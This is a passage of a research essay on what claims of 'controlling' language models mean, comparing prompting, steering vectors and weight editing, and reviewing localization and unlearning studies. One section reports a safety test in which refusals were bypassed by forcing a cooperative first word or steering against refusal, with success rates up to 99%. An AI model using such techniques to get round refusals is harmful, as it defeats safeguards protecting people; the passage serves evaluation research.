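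The plus for reliability is also doubtful. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors that work on average often have the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions. Tan and colleagues had found the same.

Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing weights for broad and lasting changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for local or temporary changes. This advice is sensible, but it also depends on the mechanism, which largely determines how long a change lasts and how far it reaches.

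Mishra and colleagues want benchmarks to report what text alone can achieve separately from what requires access to a model's internals. Besides their theorem that steered states almost never match prompted ones, Mishra and colleagues have a practical argument from safety tests. They gave several models 572 harmful requests in three ways: plainly, with a trick that forces the reply to begin with a cooperative word, and with steering against refusal. These are the shares of requests that succeeded on two versions of one model:

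| Model | Plain request | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| The same model after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well even when its activations are disturbed. Under steering alone, the original and retrained versions look almost equally unsafe. For a service that accepts only text, the retrained version did far better, although only one trick was tested and another might work. Averaging the retrained version's results on both attacks would give 45.5%, which is accurate neither for a user who can only send text nor for an attacker who has the weights.

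It is safer for a claim of control to name the specific access it requires than to call that access "black-box" or "white-box", because there are more than two levels of access. Forcing the first word of a reply requires an interface that lets the user begin the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't. Dierking and colleagues could change GPT-4.1 mini's weights by training it, but they couldn't read the weights because OpenAI doesn't release them.

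Control theory requires the most detail. In this view, "the model is controllable" means nothing until someone specifies the allowed inputs, the starting states and the readout. The formality test by Cheng and colleagues supports this, since Qwen3-4B was fully controllable with five examples in the prompt but not without them. They limit their conclusion about SmolLM3-3B accordingly, saying that it is not controllable "on this task, and with the given control".

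Not every claim of control needs a defined set of allowed inputs. "We got the model to answer Lyon" has content without one, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. Cheng and colleagues also describe controllability as "fragile", which doesn't fit their own definition well. If the inputs are part of the system, a new prompt template makes a new system, and its controllable set need not be the same. A more serious gap is that a readout for formality measures only formality, so a model could reach every level of it while getting all its facts wrong.

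The three positions are mostly compatible. The set of allowed inputs in control theory can include prompts, vectors or weight changes, so it is as neutral between mechanisms as the functional definition. Listing that set also largely specifies the access required. Criteria such as specificity and reversibility cover what a single readout leaves out. The positions disagree mainly over whether to combine results for different mechanisms into one score. Mishra and colleagues have the better case, at least for safety tests, because potential attackers differ in what they can change.

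### Changing a fact and finding where it is

An unclear claim about control can lead to a false conclusion about how a model works. The best-documented case concerns weight editing. Meng and colleagues based ROME on causal tracing, which disturbs the subject of a prompt and then restores individual activations. Their results pointed to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Editing one of these blocks works, but that doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

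In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time. They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly, and edited each fact at nine different layers. For each layer they calculated a tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability of the true answer that comes back after restoring activations around that layer:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

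They measured the success of the edit as the increase in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, noise lowers this to 0.1, and restoring one layer raises it to 0.5. The tracing effect is then 0.5. If an edit at that layer raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.02 to 0.98, the rewrite score is about 0.98.

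The tracing effect, which is used to locate where a model stores a fact, barely predicted how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

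This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably mostly reflects the gap between the last layer and the others.

But Hase and colleagues found much the same in settings where edit success had more room to vary. They tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening a true one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing and edit success were most clearly linked in a version designed to resemble causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly even when its representation of the subject was disturbed. Even there, choosing a layer by tracing worked worse than always editing the same early or middle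 layer.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" concludes that causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer may override what the others contribute. The experiments used short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

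Successfully changing a model's behavior is also weak evidence about where the model encodes that behavior. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Their edits change the outputs of attention heads while the model runs, so they are activation steering rather than weight editing.

One steering method trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then steers at the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. Steering at these heads worked much better than steering at random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that they encode truthfulness.

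Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple steering vectors with trained ones. Let $o$ be the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer and $r$ the vector after the attention block. The intervention at a chosen set of heads $S$ is

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $W_h$ holds the existing weights that carry head $h$'s output into $r$, and training sets $a$ and $b_h$. With these interventions, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training with no restriction on the heads. Among 24 random heads tried one at a time, five did as well on their own. None of the five had an accurate classifier.

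Location still made some difference, since the other 19 heads did worse. The random heads may also have benefited from the strength $a \cdot o$, which depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, including any that do encode truthfulness. But Wang and Veitch are right that success at one place shows only that an intervention there can change the behaviour. To show that a place is necessary, one has to remove it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disables selected attention heads and reports that this removes particular capabilities.

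Location may matter more if the aim is a robust edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the parts in different ways but kept the number of weights the same. Fine-tuning parts chosen by their effect on the output, as in causal tracing, often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with the earlier result.

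Guo and colleagues got better results from editing the layers where the model looks up the fact. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a classifier trained on the activations rapidly improved at identifying the sport. Edits there held up better when the question was multiple choice, and when Guo and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested whether the other half came back.

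All these studies have to infer where a model keeps a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they know the location. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only 5% of the weights, chosen at random. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

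One test of whether a method had changed the right weights compared a weight that held the personal details with one that didn't, and calculated how often the measure of change was higher for the weight that held them. Chance would give 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the existing method that best removed the details from the model's answers, scored 0.515, while a simpler method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915. The simpler method also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses after the model was trained further on other people's details.

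This is fairly good evidence that a method can suppress an answer without changing the weights that hold it. It is weaker evidence that finding those weights makes the removal last. SimNPO resisted the further training equally well for phone and driving-licence numbers, and the two methods differed in training objective as well as location. Randomly scattered weights may also be harder to find than the places where an ordinary model keeps its facts.

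Someone who edits layer 6 and gets the model to answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris" can claim to have changed the answer. They would need separate tests to show that layer 6 stored "Paris" or that the edit erased it.

### What to state

A claim of control is much easier to interpret and compare if it covers eight points:

1. The target and its level of detail. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a difference of means did about as well as prompting on broad targets and failed on exact wording.
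2. The mechanism, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For a prompt, this is its full text. For steering, it is how the researchers made the vector and where and how strongly they added it. "Steering" alone is too vague, since it covers methods as different as LoReFT and a difference of means.
3. The access that the mechanism needs, and who has it.
4. The starting conditions, which include the model, the test prompts and the sampling settings. It also matters where the prompts came from. Chang and colleagues warn that test sets built from past chats and Internet text may favour common requests.
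5. Persistence, meaning both how long the intervention stays in place and how long the behaviour lasts. Prefix Steering stops after a few tokens but can affect the whole reply.
6. The measure of success, including who or what does the scoring and whether the model chose between given answers or wrote freely. An average should come with the share of cases in which the effect was absent or reversed.
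7. The side effects tested. "No side effects" means little without a list of what the researchers looked for.
8. A baseline from another mechanism on the same targets. A prompt is usually the cheapest.

The pretraining study *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (2025) had the word "controllability" in its title before publication. The published title is better because it identifies what the study tested.

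Here is the list applied to four papers:

| | Cheng and colleagues (formality test) | Sorensen and colleagues | *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A formality score, within 0.1 | Answers that fit a given source, such as one person's views | 72 targets, from broad traits to exact words | One fact about one subject |
| Mechanism | Requests from a template, with or without examples | Further training, then examples in the prompt | Steering vectors and prompts | A rank-one change to one matrix |
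| Access | Text | Weights for training, text afterwards | Activations for steering, text for prompts | Weights |
| Starting conditions | 61 neutral openings | New tasks with a description and earlier answers | 30 test questions per target | Prompts from CounterFact |
| Persistence | Tested for up to five turns | Until someone retrains the model | While the vector or prompt is in use | Until someone changes the weights again |
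| Measure of success | Share of the scale reached, and distance from the request | Loss, accuracy and variety | A judge's scores from 0 to 4 | The new answer is more probable than the old one |
| Side effects | None measured | Instruction following and general benchmarks | Relevance and fluency | Related facts and fluency |
| Baseline | No other mechanism | Base and released versions of the models | Prompting | Fine-tuning one layer |

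The table shows why we can't use these papers to determine which model is most controllable. Cheng and colleagues are the most careful about starting conditions, but their test can't show whether the replies stayed sensible or whether steering would have worked better. Sorensen and colleagues change the weights to make prompts work better, so describing their result as only "steering" or only "fine-tuning" would be incomplete.

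### Four versions of one claim

"The model is controllable for formality" could mean any of the following:

- When a user requests a formality level with a fixed template and five labelled examples, and corrects the model after each miss, Qwen3-4B can come within 0.1 of any score from 0 to 1 by the fifth turn, from at least 90% of neutral openings.
- On 500 customer questions that were not in its training data, the instruction-tuned model replies formally at least 90% of the time when asked to be formal and at most 10% of the time when asked to be casual. For the base model, the two shares differ by less than 10 points.
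- Adding a given vector at one layer raises the average formality of freely written replies by at least 0.2, lowers it on no more than 5% of questions, and costs at most one point on MMLU. The instruction "Reply formally" achieves a smaller increase at the same cost.
- After a rank-one change to one weight matrix, at least 90% of the model's replies are formal in new conversations with no system prompt and no steering code. The model still replies casually at least 90% of the time when a user asks it to.

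The claim about the template describes what Cheng and colleagues found, at a stated confidence of 95%. The thresholds in the other claims are invented, and a real study would also have to name its model and its measure of formality. Any one of the claims could be false while the others are true. For example, a model with a formal default as rigid as the defaults Dierking and colleagues produced would reply formally in every new conversation but fail as soon as a user asked for a casual reply.

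The remedy also depends on which claim fails. If the template doesn't work, the user can try another one, and the failure is only weak evidence about whether the model can write formally. If the vector makes a fifth of the replies less formal, a better average won't help the customers who get those replies. If the weight change makes casual replies impossible, the company may prefer a system prompt, which it can remove for a single customer.

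### When a shorter statement is enough

Few claims about control need all eight points. A paper that only shows an output is possible can give just the model, the intervention, the sampling settings and the output. A researcher who steers a model only to learn how it represents formality doesn't need a prompting baseline, unless the paper recommends the steering vector as a way to get formal replies. A comparison of twenty steering methods on one benchmark can state the shared conditions once.

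A company that has tested a system prompt on its own customers' questions can skip the other mechanisms too, if the prompt works well enough and the side effects are tolerable. In everyday writing, naming the model and the mechanism usually gives readers most of what they need. "Qwen3-4B followed requests for formality when given examples" is hardly longer than "Qwen3-4B is controllable". The full list is necessary when someone ranks methods, calls a model controllable or uncontrollable in general, or relies on the result for safety.
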